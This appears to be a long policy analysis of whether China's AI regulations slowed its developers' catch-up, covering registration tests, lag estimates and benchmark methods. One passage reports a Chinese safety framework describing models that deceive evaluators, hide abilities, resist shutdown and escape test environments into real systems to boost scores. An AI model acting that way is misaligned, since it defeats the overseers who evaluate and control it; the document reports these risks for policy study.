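# Does heavy AI regulation slow frontier development? China's rules and the catch-up of Chinese AI firms

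## What is the dispute, and what would count as evidence?

Since 2021, the Chinese government has issued more than half a dozen binding national regulations on artificial intelligence, on subjects including recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, chatbots and the labelling of AI-generated content. Over the same years, Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, which had been far behind the leading American companies, came within reach of them. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, wrote in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (June 2026) that China had the world's "most extensive and burdensome AI regulations" for four years and largely caught up with the United States in that time.

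That is a puzzle for anyone who thinks heavy regulation holds an AI industry back, as many people in Washington do. Either the rules did little harm, or something else more than made up for the harm they did.

China's 2023 regulation on generative AI, the Interim Measures, requires a company to register its model with the government and test it extensively before releasing it to the public. Sheehan judges these requirements far more onerous than anything the Trump administration has considered. Some companies waited several months for permission to launch, while others were put off by the requirements and turned from generative AI to industrial applications. In mid-2023, as the regulation came into force, Chinese developers trailed the Americans by a wide margin and seemed likely to fall further back. The gap narrowed instead, and in early 2025 DeepSeek's V3 model shook Silicon Valley's confidence.

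On this account, most of the explanation lies outside policy. Capital, research talent and computing power matter far more than regulation, and China produces more top-tier AI researchers than any other country. The way Beijing regulates explains the rest. Officials call their method "small, fast, flexible": they issue narrow rules quickly, leave the details to technical standards that companies help to shape, and have learned about the technology through years of meetings with the firms. Sheehan also argues that American companies have regained some of their advantage over the past year because they have more money and computing power.

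Sheehan claims only that competition and regulation are "not incompatible". He says regulation "didn't cause" the catch-up, and he advises Washington against simply imitating Beijing. A single case is enough to show that the two are compatible, but it leaves open whether the rules slowed Chinese firms. If talent and capital matter so much more than policy, they could easily have hidden a real slowdown.

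### The argument that regulation hands China the lead

President Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on May 21, 2026, but he called off the signing hours beforehand. The order would have created a voluntary scheme in which developers gave the government access to powerful new models for up to 90 days before release. Trump told reporters, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," and said he did not want to do anything to get in the way of that lead (Fortune, 2026).

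David Sacks, until recently the White House's chief adviser on AI, had called that morning. According to Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, Sacks reportedly raised concerns that a voluntary review could become a licensing regime, slow American development and give China the lead. The drafters had anticipated the licensing concern and included a sentence disclaiming any such power. A source quoted in Axios's *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) gave a simpler reason, that Trump "just hates regulation". Twelve days later, Trump signed a version with a 30-day window.

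In *Will regulating AI let China get ahead*, Phillips (2026) calls the fear that China will get ahead the main argument against regulating AI. People who make this argument have different mechanisms in mind, and what would count as evidence depends on the mechanism.

Some worry about delay. Sacks told Fox Business in June 2026 that America was "only six to nine months ahead of China" and that an "FDA for AI", an agency that approves models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, could make America lose the race. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the Senate in 2023 that he supported licensing for some models. Two years later he told senators that prior government approval would be "disastrous" for America's position, according to Tech Brew (2025). In September 2026, after officials had examined OpenAI's Astra model under the voluntary scheme, he called the review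 a "productive process" in an interview for Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). That praise is compatible with his objection to prior approval, because a voluntary review is not an approval, but the objection is harder to reconcile with his earlier support for licensing.

Others worry about money and paperwork. Trump's order of December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), starts from the premise that American companies must be free of "cumbersome regulation" to win, and it objects to a patchwork of 50 state regimes that burdens start-ups most. CoreWeave, a company that rents out computing power for AI, had similarly argued in testimony printed in *Senate Hearing 119-143* that unclear rules deter investment and conflicting state rules raise costs. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, went furthest,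 saying in November 2025 that "China is going to win the AI race" and citing the prospect of "50 new regulations" from the states alongside China's energy subsidies. Huang issued a softer statement later the same day that China was "nanoseconds behind", according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO says China on track "to win the AI race"* (2025). Huang had a commercial stake in this debate, since Washington was barring Nvidia from selling its best chips in China.

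In remarks that the Senate Commerce Committee published in 2025 as *We Must Do Both*, Senator Ted Cruz contrasts the light American approach to the early internet with a European system of "prior approval", which Cruz says killed Europe's technology industry. The two economies were about the same size in 1993, and the American one is now more than 50% larger. But Cruz attributes that difference to shale oil and gas as well as to technology, so even on this account the comparison does not isolate the effect of regulation.

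An older form of the argument assumed that regulation was not holding China back. "Trust me, China is not busy stopping things because of regulation," said Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, in an interview quoted in *Regulate or Compete*, a 2023 post in the newsletter Navigating AI Risks. Sheehan's facts count directly against Schmidt's claim. They weaken Sacks's argument much less, because he can accept that China regulates heavily and still hold that a slower America would lose its lead. The case for regulation has had to change too. *Regulate or Compete* argued that the United States had room for guardrails because its lead was large and China's best answer to ChatGPT was "subpar". That argument no longer holds now that the lead is a matter of months.

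### A late release and a slower developer

Much of the dispute comes from treating frontier development and deployment as the same activity. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. *Frontier development* is the research, training and testing that produce such models. *Deployment* is making a model available to users as an app, an online service or weights (the model's trained parameters) that anyone can download. A government can delay deployment with almost no effect on development.

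The usual measure of who is ahead is the *lag*, the time between a leading model reaching a score on some test and a follower's model reaching the same score. Outsiders can mostly test only released models, so the lag they see combines any delay in development with any wait between finishing a model and launching it.

Suppose a firm is six months behind the leader and advances at the same speed. Its government then orders a three-month review before every release. The next model comes out three months late, and the visible lag rises to nine months. Every later model is also three months late, but the lag stays at nine months because engineers keep building the next model while officials test the previous one.

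Now suppose that the government allows immediate release but imposes rules, perhaps on what data a company may train on, that cut the developer's rate of progress by a tenth. In twelve months the developer makes the progress it would previously have made in 10.8, so it falls another 1.2 months behind every year. After *t* years the lag is 6 + 1.2*t* months. After one year it is 7.2 months, and this policy looks much gentler than the first, under which the lag stays at nine months. The lags are equal after two and a half years, and after ten years the lag under the second policy is eighteen months.

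The same arithmetic applies to a leader. If the American lead is six to nine months, as Sacks estimates, regulation that slowed American developers by a tenth would take between five and seven and a half years to erase it, assuming China's pace did not change. A compulsory 90-day wait would immediately halve a six-month lead in released products, but it would not affect what the laboratories had already built and could use internally.

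A government review can delay a model's release, slow development, or do neither. In a post quoted by NewsBusters, Sacks called the cut from 90 days to 30 "a game changer" because laboratories could now comply without delaying their releases. Government testing adds no delay if it finishes while a company is still preparing for launch. A long wait could also slow work on the next model, because a developer that earns revenue later has less to spend on it. Frazier and Rozenshtein supported the order, but they accept that a participating laboratory would release later than one that stayed out, and they consider the "compounding cost" of slower development a serious argument against it.

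A review can also take place during development. *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) discusses a proposal that laboratories evaluate their internal models before using them to build successors. If these evaluations stopped development for one month for every twelve months of work, a year's progress would take thirteen months. The developer would be almost 8% slower and would lose the time again with each generation, as under the second policy.

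### Why China's record cannot settle the matter

Nobody can observe the *counterfactual*, which is what would have happened without the regulation. What did happen in China reflects the effect of the rules mixed with the effect of everything else. Some of the companies that turned away from generative AI in 2023 might have failed anyway, but one of them might have become another DeepSeek. The lag that outsiders measured would look the same whether the rules had delayed Chinese developers by half a year or not at all.

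Beijing adjusts how strictly it regulates to how well China is doing, so comparing strict and loose periods does not solve the problem. Sheehan and Scott Singer traced this cycle in a Carnegie Endowment (2025) study. Between 2020 and 2022, when Chinese companies dominated facial recognition and many in the Communist Party believed that China had largely caught up in AI, the government cracked down on the country's technology firms. The release of ChatGPT then made it clear that China was still behind, just as its economy was faltering. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, published draft rules for generative AI that no developer could have met. Scholars objected, Baidu and other companies lobbied, and the final text in July was softer.

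Strict rules therefore tend to arrive when the industry looks strong, and the two would go together even if the rules did damage. A sceptic could also draw the opposite lesson from Sheehan's story, that Chinese companies caught up after Beijing relaxed its controls. Both versions fit the dates, because the July 2023 rules were stricter than having no regulation of generative AI but looser than what the CAC had proposed in April.

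Analysts also disagree about whether China's regime is heavy. *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, by the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang (2024), argues that the measures give the public little protection and mainly signal that the state wants the industry to grow. Zhang thinks this leniency may give Chinese firms a short-term advantage over European and American ones. But Zhang also notes that China was then the only country to require a security assessment before AI services launched. CEPA, a Washington think tank, says enforcement is lax. To the extent that these critics are right, China's success is weak evidence about the effects of rules that are strict in practice.

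The biggest problem with applying China's experience to the United States is that China was catching up, and a follower's speed may be a poor guide to a leader's. A follower can study what the leader has published and knows that the target is reachable. These advantages can offset much of the delay caused by regulation. A leader has nobody to copy, so the same rule might slow it more. However, according to an analysis summarised in *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026), slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones if China's advances are closely tied to the pace of American progress. The five-year calculation above assumed that China would keep its pace. If it slowed too, the American lead would shrink more slowly, and perhaps hardly at all.

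### A yardstick

The shrinking lag is therefore weak evidence on its own, since both sides can explain it. More specific observations are better at distinguishing between the two views. The table below covers only frontier development, so a one-time delay in releases belongs in the right-hand column, because the rules delayed deployment without slowing development.

| Where to look | Would suggest that regulation slows frontier development | Would suggest that it does not |
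|---|---|---|
| The lag over several years | It grows year after year once the rules apply, while chips, money and talent hold steady | It jumps once and then holds steady, or shrinks while officials tighten the rules |
| Finished but unreleased models | Companies have nothing better in-house than what they have released | Companies hold strong models that are only waiting for permission |
| Test scores | Models lose ability in mathematics or coding when developers train them to comply | Compliance changes the answers on restricted subjects and little else |
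| Developers' decisions | Strong teams abandon frontier work, or move it abroad, because of the rules | Teams stay, and name chips or capital as what holds them back |
| Changes in the rules | Progress speeds up after officials loosen a rule and slows after they tighten one | Progress follows the supply of chips and money, whatever officials do to the rules |
| Other countries | Strictly regulated developers fall behind rivals with similar talent, capital and computing power | The difference disappears once those resources enter the comparison |

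## What do China's rules require of a company that builds a model?

Most of China's binding AI rules apply when a company offers a service to the public. A company that only trains and tests models has far fewer duties. But some of the rules also affect development, because a company that wants to launch a chatbot has to show how it chose and cleaned its training data.

China has no single AI law. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and several ministries have issued separate regulations for particular uses of AI, which apply alongside general laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, expected a comprehensive national law to follow the first few regulations, but Duan (2026), in *China AI Note*, a lawyer's survey of the rules in force, considered one unlikely in the near future.

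### The regulations so far

The table lists the main regulations. Most of the dates come from Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

| Regulation | Date | Whom it binds | Main demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | In force March 2022 | Online services that use algorithms to rank content, set prices or schedule workers | File influential algorithms with the government; let users switch recommendations off; avoid excessive price discrimination |
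| Deep synthesis | In force January 2023 | Services that generate or alter text, images, audio or video | Label content that could mislead; register users under their real names; file the algorithm |
| Interim Measures | In force August 2023 | Generative AI services offered to the public in China | Use lawful training data; control content; register before launch |
| Labelling of AI content | In force September 2025 | Services that generate content and platforms that distribute it | Add visible labels, and hidden ones in the file's metadata |
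| AI ethics review | Issued March 2026 | Organisations whose AI work may pose ethical risks | Set up an ethics committee and review the work; submit some high-risk work to outside experts |
| Human-like interaction | In force July 2026 | Services that offer continuing emotional interaction, such as AI companions | Protect minors; counter addiction; assess safety before launch |

The first of these regulations came out of the Communist Party's alarm in 2017 that algorithms, instead of editors, were choosing the news in ByteDance's apps. It also created the algorithm registry, a government database that later regulations have reused. According to Sheehan, developers must report to the registry how they trained an algorithm and which datasets they used, and must assess the algorithm's security themselves. The government publishes a shortened version of each filing.

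The deep synthesis regulation was a response to deepfakes. The government completed it five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The CAC soon decided that chatbots needed their own rules, which became the Interim Measures.

The regulation on human-like interaction bars companies from offering virtual partners or family members to minors. Providers must step in when a user appears to be at risk of suicide, and must show reminders after two hours of continuous use. They must also repeat the safety assessment when they reach 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users.

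Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*, pointed out that the definition in the draft of this regulation could cover nearly every chatbot. The draft also required companies to get each user's consent before training a model on their conversations, which Singer and Sheehan thought would be a major blow to developers. The final version excludes work assistants and question-answering services, and it requires separate consent only for sensitive personal information.

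### Where the tests come from

Of these regulations, the Interim Measures matter most to a company that builds a language model. They require providers to uphold "core socialist values", for example, but contain no test for whether a model does so. TC260, a committee that works under the CAC's guidance, sets the tests in technical standards.

The first set was TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), usually called TC260-003. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China refined it in a national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), or GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on November 1, 2025. Some of the companies that have to meet this standard helped draft it, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, MiniMax and DeepSeek.

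The "T" in the standard's number means that it is recommended, not compulsory. But officials refer to both the standard and its predecessor, TC260-003, when they decide whether a model may launch, according to Duan, who lists both as in force. A company that ignored them would have to persuade officials in some other way to allow the launch.

### One company's route to registration

A start-up in Hangzhou that wants to offer its language model to the public as a general-purpose chatbot must register. The requirement applies to services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, which includes any general-purpose chatbot.

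Before it collects any data, the start-up must take a random sample from each source it wants to use, such as a website, a data supplier or an open dataset. If more than 5% of the sample is "illegal and unhealthy information", it may not collect from that source. The term covers 29 kinds of content, including incitement to overthrow the socialist system, defamation and the disclosure of trade secrets. After collection, the start-up must repeat the check and discard any source that fails.

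The company then filters the remaining data using keywords, manual checks or classification models (programs that sort material into categories). It needs people's consent to train on their personal information, and it must keep records of where its data came from. It must also combine any foreign data "reasonably" with Chinese data, but neither document gives a ratio.

TC260-003 also bans training on any information that Chinese law blocks. Read literally, the ban could exclude much of the foreign internet, including Wikipedia. The data-source rules in the 2025 standard contain no such ban.

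During training, the start-up must treat the safety of the model's answers as one of its main measures of quality. It also has to write its own examination, which consists of:

- a list of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords, updated weekly
- at least 2,000 questions designed to draw out bad answers, updated monthly and covering 31 kinds of risk (the 29 above, plus inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive fields such as medicine)
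- at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer
- at least 500 questions that it should not refuse

The start-up then tests samples of its data and of the model's answers. The marks are the same in both documents.

| What the start-up tests | Minimum sample | Mark | In numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% clean | No more than 160 bad items |
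| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% clean | With 100 million documents, software checks 10 million and may flag no more than 200,000 |
| Answers to the risky questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable | At least 900 acceptable answers |
| Questions that the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused | At least 285 refusals |
| Questions that it should not refuse | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused | No more than 15 refusals |

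An answer to a risky question is acceptable if it contains none of the 31 risks. A model that refused nearly everything could score very well on that test, but it would fail the last one, which uses questions the model should not refuse. Those questions cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, so a model that avoided Chinese politics altogether would fail too. The start-up has to train its model to refuse some political questions and answer others, making the wrong choice on no more than one in twenty of each kind.

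Luck plays only a small part in the 90% test. If the start-up draws 1,000 questions at random from a bank of 2,000, a model that can answer 91% of the bank acceptably will pass about 95% of the time, and one that can answer 89% will pass about 9% of the time. The result depends much more on the difficulty of the questions, which the start-up writes itself.

The CAC also tests models itself. In July 2024 the Financial Times reported that officials from the CAC's local offices were putting batches of questions to models from companies including ByteDance and Alibaba, and reviewing training data. TC260-003 describes only the company's own assessment, so a company knows the published pass marks but not what officials will ask.

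The start-up submits a report that gives its results for each requirement separately. It may hire an outside assessor. If it does the assessment itself, its legal representative must sign the report, along with the people responsible for the safety assessment and for checking that the service is lawful. The start-up also files its algorithm with the registry.

Not all of the figures are equally binding. In the 2025 standard, the 5% limit on sources and the 90% pass mark are in the main text, while the other figures are in an appendix labelled "for reference". In TC260-003, the minimum sizes of the keyword list and question banks are only recommendations. A company that misses a requirement in TC260-003 can explain why, and either show that another method works equally well or submit a plan to comply. Its report then concludes that it has "partially" met the requirements, and officials decide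 what to do. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated both documents, considers it unclear how far officials can enforce the stricter parts of the 2025 standard while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so often.

A company that builds its chatbot on someone else's model avoids the cost of training one, but TC260-003 requires that model to be already on file with the regulator.

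After the launch, the start-up must monitor what users type and suspend those who repeatedly enter forbidden material. TC260-003 set the limit at three times in a row or five times in a day, while the 2025 standard lets the company choose the number. The start-up must also handle complaints and employ enough people to supervise the service. If it finds unlawful output, the Interim Measures require it to stop the output, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities. After an important update, it repeats the safety assessment in-house, but the standard does not itself require a new registration for every version.

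### What falls outside the Interim Measures

Article 2 limits the Interim Measures to services that generate content for "the public within the territory of the People's Republic of China". It expressly exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. Han Kun Law Offices (2023) also concluded that research and internal applications fall outside the Measures.

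For a frontier developer, this exemption is very broad. The start-up could train a model far stronger than anything it has released, use it to write code or help build a successor, and never register it. It could also keep training its next model while officials examined the current one. In that respect, registration resembles the three-month review in the earlier example, which delays every release once but does not slow development.

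The exemption is less useful to a company that plans to release the model later. The checks on data sources come before collection, so a team that skipped them for a research model could not simply do them at the end. It might have to reconstruct its records, or even retrain the model on cleaner data. A company with commercial plans therefore has good reason to follow the data rules from the start, which is the main way the Interim Measures can affect development.

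The general laws on personal information and data security still apply to research, and the ethics review measures of March 2026 may too. According to Duan, the 2025 draft of those measures covered research and development in mainland China that could pose ethical risks in areas such as health, human dignity and public order. Training an ordinary language model may raise few such risks, but the exemption in the Interim Measures would not by itself excuse a laboratory from considering them.

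The Interim Measures apply to foreign companies that serve the public in China. A service may count as aimed at the Chinese market, even if its computers and data are elsewhere, when people in China can easily use it because it does not block Chinese internet addresses or check phone numbers. The CAC can have such a service blocked. The Interim Measures do not cover a Chinese company that serves only users abroad, though separate export rules may restrict it.

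The Interim Measures have no special rules for open-weight models. Because they regulate services, they arguably don't cover a company that only publishes weights for download. They do cover anyone who uses those weights to run a public chatbot in China, and the model used must be on file with the regulator. An American open-weight model that isn't on file therefore can't legally be used for such a chatbot, and a Chinese developer has to file its model if it wants other Chinese companies to build public services on it. DeepSeek and Alibaba have to file anyway because they run their own public chatbots.

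### Content, harm to users and dangerous capabilities

Registration is mostly about content control. Of the 31 risks, eight are violations of "socialist core values", which include terrorism and pornography as well as subversion. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as copyright infringement, seven concern other people's rights, and two concern inaccurate or unhelpful answers. The standard requires at least 50 test questions for each "socialist core values" or discrimination risk and at least 20 for each of the others. These minimums account for 1,130 of the 2,000 questions, and 850 of those, about three-quarters, deal with "socialist core values" or discrimination. The company can divide the remaining 870 as it likes.

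Many other duties protect users. For example, companies must label generated content, follow rules on personal data, minors and AI companions, and let users opt out of having their conversations used for training. If the opt-out is in a menu, users must be able to reach it within four clicks.

None of the 31 risks is a dangerous capability, such as the ability to carry out a cyberattack or help somebody make a biological weapon. An answer with instructions for a weapon might well fail as a danger to national security. But the tests check a model's answers to a set of questions, and a model could pass them all and still have a dangerous capability. TC260-003 did tell companies to be cautious about AI that might deceive people or copy itself, and to pay attention to malware and chemical and biological weapons. It set no test or threshold for any of these, and the main text of the 2025 standard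 omits the passage.

Europe's and California's priorities are the opposite of China's. The European Union's AI Act does not require tests of the political content of a model's answers, and a developer can release a general-purpose model without government approval. But the developer must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model poses a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, the developer must also assess and reduce that risk, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

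California's SB 53, passed in 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish their methods for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from models that they use only internally. Smaller developers of such models must still report critical safety incidents to the state. SB 53 does not require approval before a model is launched. A Chinese company therefore faces stricter requirements at launch, but a large American developer that uses a powerful model only internally has duties in California that the Interim Measures would not impose in China.

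China addresses dangerous capabilities in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, published in September 2026, which describes models that obtain access without permission, hide their abilities, deceive evaluators and resist being shut down. It mentions cases in which models broke out of test environments and entered real outside systems to improve their scores, and it warns that AI has begun to accelerate its own improvement. It also gives guidance on model research and development, which the Interim Measures do not cover. However, its first priority is promoting AI innovation.

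The framework is not binding. The legal scholar Wen Yuheng told China Central Television that regulators may use it as a benchmark when they supervise companies (excerpted in China Daily, *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary*, 2026). The committee has updated it every year. Version 1.0, in 2024, covered flaws in the technology and risks in its use. Version 2.0 added wider effects, such as those on jobs. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found that this version showed growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and loss of control over AI. Version 3.0 focuses more on agents, which carry out tasks on their own.

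Guidance of this kind can lead to binding rules quickly. Version 2.0 of the framework listed dependence on human-like AI products as a risk in September 2025. The CAC published draft rules for these products that December, and the final rules took effect in July 2026, ten months after the framework appeared. If rules on cyberattacks or loss of control took the same path, officials would have to examine what a model can do, and would have reason to do so before the company offered it to anyone.

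## How close have Chinese models come to the American frontier?

Estimates published in 2026 put the best Chinese models two to eight months behind the best American ones. The gap looked much wider in 2023, when Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding, three specialists on Chinese AI, argued in Foreign Affairs that China's prowess in language models was overrated.

Scores from 2023 put Chinese models well behind American ones. On Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one, OpenAI's GPT-4 had more than 1,300 points in May 2023 and the best Chinese model had fewer than 1,000, according to Fortune (2026). Arena's points work much like chess ratings, so a 300-point lead means voters would prefer GPT-4's answer about 85% of the time. The Chinese model in the chart in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) is ChatGLM-6B, which was small even then,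 so the comparison probably exaggerated China's weakness. But Zhang Yaqin, who founded Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research, also thinks China was two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

### The models that closed the gap

According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, the first Chinese model to surpass GPT-4 came out in May 2024, 14 months after GPT-4. DeepSeek then moved much faster, publishing V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before answering. In February, it was five points behind the leading American model on the Arena leaderboard, which is practically a tie. American technology stocks temporarily lost more than a trillion dollars in value after R1's release.

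Other Chinese companies soon caught up with DeepSeek. Alibaba released Qwen3 and Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 in 2025. In the first half of 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek released V4 Pro, and Z.ai released GLM-5 and GLM-5.2. In July, Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 ranked third on the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, behind one model each from Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NDTV, Alibaba said its new Qwen3.8 Max Preview was second only to Anthropic's Fable 5.

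The Americans pulled away again in September and October, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all released new flagship models while Chinese companies released mostly smaller, cheaper ones. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, the Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) described two gloomy months in which people asked whether domestic models were finished. On October 23, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a version of K3 with further training. It took fourth place on the same index, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026).

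### How the US government arrived at eight months

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US government body that tests AI models. In April 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had tested until then. CAISI (2026) concluded that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier.

CAISI borrows its method from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who answered different questions. Every model has an ability, θ, and every task has a difficulty, δ. The chance *p* that a model solves a task is

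*p* = σ(θ − δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty (δ) equals the model's ability (θ), and a better chance on anything easier. CAISI can't observe either value directly, so it estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It gives equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

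The formula is easier to use with odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A model's odds on a task are e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in their abilities. CAISI reports ability on a scale where each additional 200 points triples the odds.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out in April 2026, scored 1260 on this scale, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so the 460-point gap means GPT-5.5's odds are about 12.5 times DeepSeek's. Given the margins of error on the two scores, the ratio could be anywhere from about 10 to 16.

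What that means in practice depends on how hard the task is:

| DeepSeek V4 Pro's chance | DeepSeek's odds | GPT-5.5's odds | GPT-5.5's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 1.4 | 58% |
| 50% | 1 | 12.5 | 93% |
| 90% | 9 | 112.5 | 99% |

DeepSeek and GPT-5.5 look almost equal on easy tests, but GPT-5.5 scores much higher on harder ones. On three sets of mathematics competition problems, DeepSeek scored 96% or 97% and GPT-5.5 scored between 96% and 100%. On PortBench, where a model has to rewrite a program in another programming language, DeepSeek scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, DeepSeek scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%.

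CAISI estimated how far DeepSeek's V4 Pro lagged by looking for an older American model of the same ability. The closest match was GPT-5, which was about eight months old. DeepSeek's own technical report had suggested a much smaller lag, because V4 Pro did about as well on its benchmarks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were only two months old.

CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag deserves more weight than DeepSeek's estimate, because CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results. However, outsiders cannot check all of its work, since PortBench is private. The method also reduces each model to a single number, which hides differences between subjects. Opus 4.6 scored 199 points higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro overall, but DeepSeek did better on all three mathematics tests.

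Two months later, the same method gave a shorter lag of six months. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as capable as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released the previous December.

### Counting the days on public indices

The smallest estimate comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by the AI researcher Raschka (2026). Raschka counts back from the day each major open-weight model's weights became public to the first day a closed model with an equal or higher score was publicly available. The scores come from Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which allows comparisons over several years.

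Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score. By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days, only because 29 more days had passed without an open-weight model overtaking Kimi.

The lag falls when a better Chinese model comes out, then grows by one day every day until the next one. If a Chinese company matches a two-month-old American score every four months, the lag is two months on each release day, almost six months just before the next release, and four months on average. Two estimates of the same progress could therefore differ by a factor of two, depending on whether they measure the lag only on release days or average it over every day.

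On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, the best Chinese model trailed the leading American model by an average of seven months from 2023 to December 2025. The lag ranged from four to 14 months. For each day, Epoch takes the best Chinese model and calculates how long ago the leading American model last scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. By December 2025, no Chinese model had surpassed OpenAI's o3, released that April, so the lag was about eight months.

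Epoch AI's more recent figures compare open-weight models with closed ones. This is nearly the same as comparing Chinese models with American ones, because almost all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American models are closed. From January to late May 2026, open-weight models lagged by an average of four months. By the scores behind that average, Kimi K2.6 was about five months behind when it came out in April, because Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored higher the previous November.

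Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gets a similar result from a different kind of test. The evaluation group METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by the time a person would need. Mozilla calculates that closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open-weight models can. The length closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so a factor of 1.74, or 0.8 of a doubling, puts open-weight models about 4.4 months behind.

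Stanford HAI measures the gap in Arena points instead of time. In March 2026, the best American model scored 1,503 and the best Chinese one, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, scored 1,464. Stanford HAI called this a 2.7% lead and concluded that the gap "has effectively closed".

The percentage means little, because the zero point of a chess-style rating is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would not change any model's chance of winning, but it would cut the American lead to 1.6%. A 39-point lead means that voters would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. That is a small lead, but Arena measures which answers people like, and a voter may not notice that one model can complete a day's programming work and the other cannot. Stanford also cites research suggesting that companies can improve their position by adapting their models to Arena.

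Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 15% early in 2026, 9% in May and 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September, according to China Daily. These estimates are also hard to interpret, because without knowing the scale, a reader cannot tell how much time a 3% gap represents.

### Why the estimates disagree

The gap varies almost fivefold with the choice of measure, according to an analysis of 447 models by SPAR (2026), a research programme. Part of the reason is that developers may optimise a model for a well-known public benchmark, or the benchmark's questions may end up in the training data by accident. Private tests reduce both problems, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did much worse on CAISI's private PortBench than its results on public tests suggest. But it also scored 32% on a public set of hacking challenges, against GPT-5.5's 71%, so keeping tests private cannot explain the whole difference.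 The benchmarks that DeepSeek left out of its report were also harder for its model.

SPAR found that the scores companies report for their own models are on average five percentage points higher than independent ones, with no significant difference between American and Chinese companies. This bias largely cancels out when both scores come from the developers, but not when someone compares a Chinese company's own score with an independent score for an American model.

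A bigger problem is that developers choose which benchmark results to publish. Moonshot published results for Kimi K3 on 35 benchmarks. By scaling01's count, K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Fable 5 on 12. These results suggest that K3 was somewhere between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, but a different set of benchmarks could have given a different order.

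The measured lag also depends on which date counts as a model's release. People could use Kimi K3.1 Pro through Moonshot's own service 12 days before they could download it, so its lag was 52 days by the first date and 64 by the second. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but released it in April 2025, so the choice shifts its date by four months.

None of these measures covers unreleased models, and Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The true lag in frontier development is longer than the measured one if American companies hold back strong models for longer than Chinese companies do, and shorter if Chinese companies hold theirs back longer, for example while awaiting registration.

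### A wide gap in hacking

A model can score well overall and still have a serious weakness in one field. Kimi K3 was third on the Intelligence Index, and by Raschka's count it was only 95 days behind. In July 2026, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Kimi K3's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

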